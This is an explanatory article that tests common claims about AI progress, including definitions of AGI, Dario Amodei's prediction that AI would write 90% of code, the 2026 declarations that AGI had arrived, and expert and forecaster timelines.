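# Common claims about AI progress: imminent AGI, exponential growth and AI as a solution to everything

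## What are the common claims about AI progress, and how can they be tested?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for work that usually takes human thought, such as writing, programming or diagnosing illness. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, executives, investors and commentators have made sweeping claims about how fast the field is moving and how far it will go. Most are versions of four claims: that AI will soon be as capable as people, that its abilities grow exponentially, that it will solve humanity's biggest problems, and, from skeptics, that progress has stalled or was mostly hype.

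### The claims at their strongest

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though companies and researchers define it differently. The strong claim is that today's methods, given more money and computing power, will produce it within a few years. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2025 that "systems that start to point to AGI are coming into view". *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) quotes him alongside a bolder claim from Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, that AGI "could come as early as 2026".

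A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over each equal period, as savings do at compound interest. In a 10 March interview, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025), Amodei argued that AI's abilities grow this way. He recalled that around 2019, a group at OpenAI noticed that models improved at all kinds of tasks as researchers added computation and data. Training a model then cost $1,000 or $10,000, and the group forecast that the pattern would continue as costs rose into the billions. Amodei said "the same exponential trends" would lead in two to four years to models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields. He put his confidence at 70 or 80 percent and acknowledged that the technology might stop where it was.

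The third claim is that a shortage of expert thinking holds back cures and other great advances, and that AI will end the shortage. Amodei made a version of this claim about medicine the same evening. The last century's victories were against viruses and bacteria, which he called relatively easy, whereas cancer, Alzheimer's and major depression are disorders of whole systems. He said, "If we can solve these with AI, we will have a much better world," but the popular claim usually omits the "if."

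Sceptics make two arguments, one about the technology and one about the motives of the companies selling it. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said in February 2025 that "just scaling up" the language models behind today's chatbots would not produce AI as capable as people. Barfield also cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, in which more than three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt made the argument about motives in March 2025, saying that companies had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". Neither LeCun nor the survey's respondents were saying that progress had stopped, and a person can doubt that scaling leads to AGI while still expecting next year's models to be much better.

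### Terms that recur

A large language model is a neural network, a program made of many simple calculating units. Training strengthens or weakens the connections between these units. Developers first train the network on very large amounts of text until it predicts well what comes next. They then train it to follow instructions and solve problems, for instance by reinforcing answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train the model, run the finished version and carry out experiments.

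An agent is a model that uses tools over many steps to finish a task, for example by running code or browsing the web. Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One widely quoted measure, the time horizon, is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a human expert rather than the model. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take an expert four hours.

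A forecaster's median date is the date that the event is equally likely to happen before or after, so someone with a median of 2032 still sees an even chance that it will happen later. A group's median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that allows for chance variation in the sample, but not for having measured the wrong thing. A sound method for 95% intervals captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated studies.

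### Five questions for any claim

1. What exactly does the speaker assert? Altman's "coming into view" is compatible with almost any future.
2. By what date? Amodei's forecast of Nobel-level models falls due between March 2027 and March 2029, so it remains open in December 2026.
3. Measured how? "Exponential" needs a quantity. In the March 2025 interview Amodei said that the cost of a given level of model was falling about fourfold a year while spending on models rose about tenfold. Both are exponential trends, and neither is a measure of ability.
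4. On which kinds of task? AI may advance quickly on verifiable tasks, whose results people can check cheaply and reliably, such as a formal proof or a program with tests. That pace need not carry over to running a school.
5. What would show it false? Sceptics owe an answer too. If a company reached human-level AI with large language models plus one new technique, LeCun could fairly reply that this was not "just scaling up".

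### A worked example: 90% of the code

Amodei's best-known prediction is a useful example because its deadline has passed and people still disagree about whether it came true. In the March 2025 interview, he expected that within three to six months we would be in a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He added that in twelve months AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code". He presented this second claim only as a possibility, but within the week the business magazine Entrepreneur reported that he had said AI would write every line of code within a year.

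Amodei's claim is ambiguous in two places. "The code" could mean everything that programmers anywhere produce or, more charitably, the code at Anthropic. "Writing" could mean producing lines that engineers then merge (accept into the shared code base), or producing any line that someone found useful, even in a script that runs once. Amodei still expected a human to specify the app, settle the overall design and judge whether it was secure, so he did not forecast the end of programming.

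The prediction's window ran from June to September 2025. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published that October by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, interprets the window as a median forecast of about four and a half months, which implies roughly a 65% chance of success by the sixth month. On that reading, one miss is some evidence against the forecaster, but not much. Its author, who had expected the prediction to fail, guesses that the sceptical forecast has an advantage of "a little over 1 bit", meaning that it would have given the actual outcome somewhat more than twice the probability that Amodei's did.

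Amodei's prediction is difficult to test partly because the share of code written by AI is hard to measure. Redwood Research had to base its estimates on Amodei's remarks and conversations with Anthropic employees. These estimates suggested that AI wrote about half of the merged lines across the company, and around 90% on a minority of teams. Counting every useful line brought the company-wide share closer to 90% than to 50%, though the result could change considerably depending on which lines were included. Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then moments later narrowed this to "many teams".

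The evidence about code worldwide was even weaker. The Information, a technology news site, asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction soon after the deadline. Claude gave it an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is poor support for any exact figure, but both estimates are far below 90%.

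The kind of task matters even within programming. Rahul Sonwalkar, founder of the startup Julius AI, told The Information that it would not be surprising if AI wrote or first drafted 90% of frontend code, the code for the part of a website or app that users see. Amodei said programming was one of the areas where AI was advancing most. He expected other industries to follow, but success with code would not by itself prove that they will.

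A natural way to test the prediction is to count the lines of code merged in September 2025. If people still wrote more than a tenth of them, the prediction was false. Redwood Research estimates that people at Anthropic did.

The share of Anthropic's code written by AI then kept climbing. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of the company's programming tool Claude Code, was saying that AI wrote 100% of his code. In June, *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026) gave 80% for Anthropic's production code as a whole. The latest figure comes from the company's filing for its stock market listing, which it amended on 2 November 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic*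 (Europa Press, 2026) quotes the filing as saying that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. A company is legally accountable for what it tells investors in such a filing, so this figure is more reliable than one from an interview. If the various percentages count roughly the same thing, Anthropic passed 90% some fifteen to eighteen months after the prediction, a little later than even Redwood Research's sceptical guess of nine to fifteen months.

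AI's share of new code is less clear outside Anthropic. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) draws on a survey of over 15,000 professional developers, conducted between May and July 2026. Their answers put the share at 47%, according to Cross's *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (2026). On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, agents drafted more than 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) in September, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), which looked back at the prediction one year later, supposed that AI's share of all new lines was probably already above 90%.

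That was a commentator's hunch, but it does not strictly contradict the survey. Suppose nine developers write 100 lines each by hand while a tenth has agents produce 8,100. The AI-written share averages 10% across the ten developers, but AI has written 90% of all the lines. Daring Fireball adds that much of the new code belongs to software that nobody would have written before, which raises AI's share without taking over any existing work.

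| Whose code, and what counts as writing it | At the deadline, September 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All new code, worldwide | False, apparently by a wide margin | Unsettled: the survey points to about half, and a count of lines could run much higher |
| Code merged at Anthropic | False: about half | True: over 90% of contributions |
| Every useful line at Anthropic, including scripts that run once | Close to true, but hard to measure | Almost certainly true |
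| Code merged by particular Anthropic teams | True for a minority of teams | True for more of them |

### Tests, daily use and society

Amodei complained in September 2025 that some people had declared the prediction false "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers", a reason unrelated to any row of that table. The complaint was fair, because what a system can do in a test, what it does reliably in use and what it changes in society are different matters, and evidence about one settles little about the others.

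OpenAI's model GPT-4 scored well on bar exams, but critics cited in *Beyond the AI hype*, a guide for policymakers from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, replied that the model had probably seen the questions in training. They also objected that "it's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day." Reliability also varies by task. According to the guide, the rate at which OpenAI's models made things up when summarising a document fell from 3.5% in November 2023 to 0.8% in January 2025. Broader tests with open-ended questions showed no such clear decline.

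The percentage of code that AI writes can overstate the consequences of its use. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that when Claude writes 90% of the code, "you need just as many software engineers". In his account, they edit, supervise groups of models and write the hardest 10% themselves.

More code does not mean proportionally more value. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. By the third quarter, the daily volume per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average, according to Europa Press. In July, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, used code output to estimate how much AI had sped up Anthropic's researchers. Its models gave factors of roughly 2.3 to 2.9, but METR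 warned that even these could be too high if AI takes more than twice as many lines to do the same job, or if much of the extra output is low-stakes code worth 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code.

Developers elsewhere report something similar. According to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), a survey by the software company Atlassian found that the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, and only 28% noticed less friction in their work than before AI. These figures are self-reported, and developers who have grown used to working with agents may underestimate the time they save. But the drop came as agents were doing more of the coding.

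## What does it mean to say that AGI is here or close?

The prediction that AI would write 90% of the code was hard to grade, even though lines of code can be counted. The claim that AGI has arrived is even harder to grade, because the people who make it use quite different tests. A model can pass one of those tests and fall far short of another.

### How a fringe label became a company goal

In the 1990s AI went through one of its "winters", when money and interest dried up. Ben Goertzel belonged to a small group that still wanted to build machines able to think about anything. He recalls in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that if you even mentioned the idea, "people thought you were a nutcase". In the early 2000s Goertzel needed a title for a book of essays by like-minded researchers, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence".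 Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in a 1997 paper on military technology, but Goertzel's circle adopted it as the name for their shared goal.

"General" stood for breadth, in contrast to programs that did one job, such as playing chess. In 2007 Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the idea a mathematical form:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here V is the reward that an agent π can expect in an environment μ, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum runs over every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. Nobody can calculate the score, because no procedure finds K in every case. But the formula gives an exact form to the early idea that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can reach goals in many different settings. It makes no reference to human beings, and Goertzel still calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

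People who used the term brought it into business. Legg co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, and Google bought the company four years later. By the time OpenAI wrote AGI into its charter in 2018, comparison with people had become central to the term's meaning. The term has continued to take on more ambitious meanings. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now talk about AGI really mean superintelligence or are asking whether a machine is conscious.

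### The main definitions

In OpenAI's charter, AGI means systems that work with a high degree of autonomy and do better than people at "most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). "Most" could mean most occupations, most hours or most of the wage bill, and the definition covers plumbing and nursing as well as office work. Journalists often paraphrase it loosely. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) gives the company's old definition as a system that does all economically valuable work as well as people or better, which covers more work but sets a lower standard. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) attributes to OpenAI a definition that doesn't mention work, systems "generally smarter than humans".

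OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest early backer, needed a more precise definition of AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) cites press reports from December 2024 that the two companies had agreed OpenAI would have AGI only when it developed systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. That threshold is precise, but it measures profit rather than capability. A mediocre model could meet it with enough subscribers, while a brilliant model would fall short if its makers gave it away.

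The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of experts on AI, uses a test based on work. AI must match a professional at the 90th percentile, someone better than nine in ten of their peers, on 90% of non-physical tasks. It may cost at most five times as much as the human. The test excludes physical work such as plumbing, but its standard is well above the level of the average office worker.

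Other definitions compare AI with human abilities. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind defined five levels instead of a single threshold, similar to the levels used for self-driving cars. An "Emerging" AGI is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A "Competent" AGI is at least as good as the median skilled adult, "Expert" the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. They thought the Competent level was closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

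*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard for AGI. It scores models on ten broad abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence, including reasoning, visual processing and long-term memory, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. A model could score 90% without being able to store such memories, but a person with the same limitation could not hold most jobs.

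Legg's own current standard is lower. His "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do, so an agent that lacks even one cognitive ability most people have doesn't qualify. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, means something closer to the full range of human cognition, including the achievements of the greatest scientists. He has suggested testing for this by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Success would be remarkable evidence, but failure would be harder to interpret because the writing that survives from before 1911 is a small fraction of what today's models learn from.

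Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI series of puzzles, as saying that AGI will exist once nobody can create benchmarks that are easy for humans and impossible for AI.

### Did AGI come with the first language models?

Musser separates breadth from skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. On this view, AGI has already arrived. "We got AGI when we started to have language," says Agüera y Arcas, who made the case with Peter Norvig of Stanford University in a 2023 essay.

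Their argument starts from next-word prediction, a training task that sounds as narrow as chess but takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world to do well. A model that has acquired both can do things nobody directly trained it to do. Agüera y Arcas calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Users can then ask the system for an open-ended range of things.

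People who lose the ability to speak through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, which suggests that language and reasoning are separate faculties in humans. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division, and that they can use other software for tasks they do poorly.

The evidence on breadth supports him. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) describes chatbots as programs proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words. This is a fair description of the first stage of training, but it is a poor guide to what the finished system can do. OpenAI says that Astra can lay out a circuit board, build a 3D city scene and draft a tax return, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). In the company's video, the model formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while booking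 a tennis court. These staged demonstrations show that the model is not a one-task program, but they show little about how often it fails.

Two veterans of the early AGI community still say AGI isn't here. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness objects to how much data and computing power the models use. He argues that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason better. Astra falls far short of that standard, since OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing.

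The objection is accurate as a description, but it adds a condition that most definitions of AGI leave out. An employer who wants a contract checked does not care how much text the model was trained on. Efficient learning matters where there is little data, as with a rare disease or the habits of one small firm. Models are getting better at this. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in situations that are new to the model, and Forlini reports that Astra scored 98.6% on it, compared with 7.8% for OpenAI's previous best model. Astra seems to adapt quickly once it is trained, though training it still takes an enormous amount of data.

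Goertzel, who uses Astra, finds that it lacks a creative spark and only does faster what he could do on his own. But he is one user, and matching a leading AI researcher is already more than some of the definitions require. Astra's reported results in mathematics also count against his view. Fried reports that it helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers, and ZN.ua's *OpenAI за крок до загального ШІ* (2026) links to a report that it had solved problems researchers had worked on for decades. A narrower doubt is whether a model can come up with a new theory, as Einstein did, rather than answer questions people have already posed.

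Musser also notes that current models cannot keep learning. A new employee can learn from a mistake within days, and after a year knows things about the firm that nobody wrote down. A model starts each job with the same trained network, and anything it has learned since training must fit into notes that it can read back. This gap matters for nearly every definition of AGI that compares AI with a person at work.

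### The definitions applied to the models of late 2026

By December 2026, the strongest publicly available models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The most direct evidence of how well AI agents do paid work is the Remote Labor Index, which tests them on real freelance projects. Anthropic reported in November that Fable 5.2 did at least as well as a human professional on 41.3% of the projects, compared with about 21% for the original GPT-6 Astra. The projects are not a representative sample of work in the economy, and they include no physical jobs.

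| Definition | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended range of tasks (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Met, since about 2023 | Users can set these models almost any question or digital task, including ones for which nobody trained them |
| "Emerging AGI" (Google DeepMind) | Met | Morris and colleagues already put ChatGPT at this level in 2023 |
| "Competent AGI" (Google DeepMind) | Undecidable | The models beat the median skilled adult at many tasks, but Morris and colleagues fixed no list of tasks to check |
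| "Minimal AGI" (Legg) | Unmet | People typically go on learning from experience and the models do not; Legg himself still treats it as a future event |
| Full marks on ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Unmet | One of the ten is storing new long-term memories |
| Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Unmet, on present evidence | The best result on remote freelance projects is below half, before physical work enters the count |
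| $100 billion in profits (OpenAI and Microsoft) | Unmet, as far as outsiders can tell | No developer has reported profits near that from its models, though "able to generate" leaves room for argument |
| 90th-percentile professional on 90% of non-physical tasks (Forecasting Research Institute) | Unmet | 41.3% is far from 90%, and the comparison was with one professional's work, not with the top tenth |
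| Full range of human cognition (Hassabis) | Unmet | Continual learning is missing, and Hassabis still puts AGI some years away |
| General relativity from 1911 knowledge (Hassabis) | Undecidable | Every public model has already read Einstein, so someone would have to train a new one |
| No benchmark left that is easy for people and impossible for AI (Chollet) | Undecidable | Astra has nearly exhausted ARC-AGI-3, but nobody has shown that a successor is impossible |

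Models meet the definitions of AGI that require breadth, but not those that require doing nearly everything well. So someone who says in December 2026 that AGI is here can be right if they mean something close to the definitions in the first two rows, but most listeners will think they mean something closer to the charter's definition.

### The declarations of 2026

In March, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the best-known declaration that AGI is here. The host of the Lex Fridman Podcast had defined AGI as an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars, a definition he called ridiculous. He asked Huang whether that was five, ten, 15 or 20 years away (*Transcript for Jensen Huang*, 2026). "I think it's now," Huang said. "I think we've achieved AGI."

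Huang was claiming only that an agent could get lucky once. "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever," he pointed out. He said an agent might build a simple app that a few billion people paid 50 cents to use, and the business might close soon afterwards. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Fridman had asked for much more, including finding customers, managing and building a team.

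By August, Huang had come to dislike the term "AGI". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (2026) reports that he told investors the milestone was senseless and that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. A general intelligence for certain tasks is close to a contradiction in terms. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that less than two weeks later, after Astra's release, Huang announced that "AGI has arrived". He also noted that OpenAI had trained the model on Nvidia's chips and had 400,000 more on the way. His interest in selling chips is a reason to check his claim, but it does not make the claim false.

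OpenAI's leaders disagreed about how close the company was to AGI. Heath's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026), a TIME feature published on 26 August, drew on dozens of hours of interviews, according to ZN.ua. In ZN.ua's account, Sam Altman said that the company was not quite there, but that he expected it to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. He associated the label with a model that invents something new and important. Research head Mark Chen put progress towards the charter's goal at 80%, though it is not obvious what that percentage measures. OpenAI president Greg Brockman suggested that people might later regard the present period as the time when AGI was created.

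Altman's forecast has the merit of giving a date, which has not yet passed. It will still be difficult to judge whether it came true, because the system would be inside OpenAI, where outsiders could not test it, and Altman would decide what to call it.

Brockman went further eight days after the TIME article, in the briefing for Astra's launch on 3 September. He left it to others to decide whether the model qualified as AGI but added, "I think we're there," according to a Washington Post report relayed by Constantin. He also told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he had once predicted. He said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", called Astra a reasonable choice for the first AGI model, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era."

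When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman did not say yes. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report from The New Stack in which Brockman calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". He said that it no longer triggered anything in a contract, a reference to the earlier agreement with Microsoft, and that it was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". A claim to have achieved AGI in that sense cannot be tested. Siegler thinks Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term, and predicted that every headline would include the welcome anyway, as several did.

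Brockman gave a personal opinion about AGI without defining the term. His opinion looks premature under the definition in OpenAI's charter, since Astra matched professionals on only about a fifth of the freelance projects. OpenAI's benchmark results are still evidence of a large advance, whether or not anyone calls it AGI.

### Should researchers stop aiming at AGI?

A year earlier, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued that the field should give up AGI as its guiding goal. They described six "traps" and said that talk of AGI makes each of them worse.

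Of the traps the paper describes, the illusion of consensus is the easiest to see in the events of 2026. People think they agree because they use the same word. A second trap is bad science, because nobody can refute a claim about a concept that has no fixed meaning. Researchers may also treat a choice about what is worth building as purely technical. Or they may take up a goal because money or luck favours it, and the paper's example is the charter's focus on economic value. "Generality debt" means putting off deciding which kind of generality is wanted, and the paper counts eight kinds in machine learning alone. The last trap is exclusion, in which a few well-funded companies set goals for technology that affects everyone. The paper recommends pursuing many specific goals at once and having a wider range of people choose them.

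A vague term like "AGI" can still mark a real threshold. "Adult" is also vague, since no particular birthday turns a child into an adult and countries draw the line at different ages, but the difference between children and adults is real and the law relies on it. Similarly, a chess program fails every test in the table, while a system that passed them all would change working life enormously. The vagueness causes trouble only for systems between these two, which include the models of 2026.

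Better definitions can narrow that middle ground. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider this view, with Google DeepMind's levels as their main example, and concede that they cannot rule out such efforts succeeding. The Forecasting Research Institute's test partly meets their first recommendation while keeping a threshold, because it is specific enough for someone to be wrong about it. Their paper also gives less evidence of the damage done by AGI talk than its list of traps suggests. Chasing benchmark scores and confusing engineering with science are old problems in machine learning, and the paper does not measure how much AGI talk has added to them.

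The paper's rebuttal is stronger on how people hear the word "AGI". However carefully a researcher defines it, the paper argues, "intelligence" and "generality" imply promises beyond that definition, and interested parties can attach hopes or fears to them to support demands for power and money. Brockman's briefing fits this account well. He hedged repeatedly, but the sentence that spread was the one he did not hedge. Hanna and Bender go further, saying that AGI does not refer to any particular imminent technology. That was a fair criticism of many speeches, but it does not apply to a definition that specifies a percentile, a share of tasks and a cost limit.

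There can also be good reasons to ask about AGI even if research is not organised around it. The paper argues persuasively that a laboratory can work on drug design or reliable memory and judge each by its own results. But a finance ministry still needs to know whether AI will soon be able to do most office work. Without the term "AGI", it would have to specify what share of tasks and what standard of quality it means, which would improve the question.

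## When do experts and forecasters expect AGI?

Definitions of AGI differ so much that a forecast means little without one. It also matters when a forecast was made, since many people changed their predicted dates by years during 2025 and 2026. The forecasts below range from the end of 2026 to 2116. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, compares five groups of forecasters and concludes that none is especially reliable.

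### Company leaders

The people who run AI companies give some of the earliest dates, but each is predicting a different achievement. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI, by which he means the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). On 25 November his colleague Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance that "Minimal AGI", Legg's lower standard, would arrive before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The two forecasts are compatible because Legg's milestone should come first.

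Sam Altman has set a deadline of the end of 2026 for an internal system he would call AGI. In March 2025, Dario Amodei forecast Nobel-level models, though he may no longer hold that view. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts when forecasters expect AI to do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Amodei is among those who moved their dates later between 2025 and early 2026.

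### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. Some of them estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined estimates gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, assuming science continued without major disruption.

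Other respondents estimated when machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet it is 69 years later. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the researchers assigned versions of the questions at random, which makes it very unlikely that one group happened to be more sceptical, so the wording must account for most of the gap. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes the same pattern in earlier surveys.

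It is less clear why the wording matters so much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, attributes the later date to the need for businesses to adopt the technology before full automation can happen. But AI Impacts defined full automation by whether machines "could be built" to do the work, regardless of adoption. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have pictured jobs such as the priesthood, in which people would still want a human, or may not have thought carefully. Another possibility is that "task" brings to mind something small, such as translating a page, while "occupation" brings to mind everything a surgeon does in a year. Anyone who quotes 2047 as the date AI researchers expect is choosing one of the two answers they gave.

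The headline year from even one survey question depends on how the answers are analysed. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, and an analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement. Suppose three researchers put the chance of AGI by 2047 at 90%, 35% and 25%. The mean is 50%, which would make 2047 the headline year, but an analyst who used the median, 35%, would report a later one.

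AI Impacts kept its survey questions almost identical, so the change between surveys is more informative than any single forecast. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year with a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047 for tasks and from 2164 to 2116 for occupations. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 with 1,580 respondents. Its summary, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so expectations seem to have moved earlier again.

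Sceptics more often cite the 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. This is evidence against the claim that more money and computing power alone will be enough. It doesn't show that respondents thought AGI was far away, because the question didn't cover timing or whether current methods plus a new idea might succeed. A researcher who expected a breakthrough in 2028 could have answered "very unlikely" and still expected AGI by 2030.

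### The expert panel's forecast of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel includes AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. The institute also questions superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly of political and economic events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* presents a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

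For this survey, AGI meant a commercially available system that passes the institute's test against professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The comparison is with how people performed in 2025. A footnote in the same article describes the standard as "top human performance", which would be harder to reach.

Panellists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert put it at 80%. Assuming that this happens, experts gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

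The experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that the panel will recognise AGI this century, and there is a 20% chance that it will not. Allowing for that, the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

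To answer the question, panellists must also predict their colleagues' opinions. Someone who thinks AGI will exist in 2040, but that experts will argue about it for another five years, should answer 2045. Experts in an earlier survey also had to predict opinions, estimating what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been "rapid". The institute reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress, but corrected the wording after criticism, according to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel.

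Other answers from the spring survey suggest that AI could transform society before it meets this definition. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI's impact would rank with that of agriculture and an 11% chance that it would rank with the rise of humans. The total of 35% is well above the 20% chance of AGI by 2039 implied by their other answers. Part of the difference may arise because the first figure uses averages and the second uses medians.

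### Metaculus and the superforecasters

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from its users, and nearly 2,000 people have contributed to its question about AGI. As of February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. In 2020, their median forecast was 50 years away. In the year to February 2026, though, the 25% and 50% dates both moved two years later.

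Metaculus's definition of AGI explains some of the difference between its forecast and the expert panel's. It sets four conditions, including general robotic ability, which a system that could do all office work might lack. But none of the conditions requires a system to work independently for long stretches or produce new scientific insight. 80,000 Hours argues that a model could meet all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

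Skilled forecasters have disagreed even when they used the same definition. In 2022, a group of 33 superforecasters applied the Metaculus conditions and gave a 25% chance of AGI by about 2048. A year later, Samotsvety, a team with an excellent forecasting record, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. ChatGPT was released between the two forecasts, and Samotsvety's members had chosen to study AI much more closely, perhaps because they already thought it important.

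### How Daniel Kokotajlo's dates moved

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, belongs to the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that regularly publishes its revisions. In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how superhuman AI might arrive. Many readers took the title as a prediction. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year, while their medians were somewhat later. A forecast can peak in 2027 and still have more than half of its probability on later years.

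Kokotajlo's dates moved later during 2025. That December, the AI Futures Project released a new model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). It put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

Forecasts moved earlier again in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches that milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

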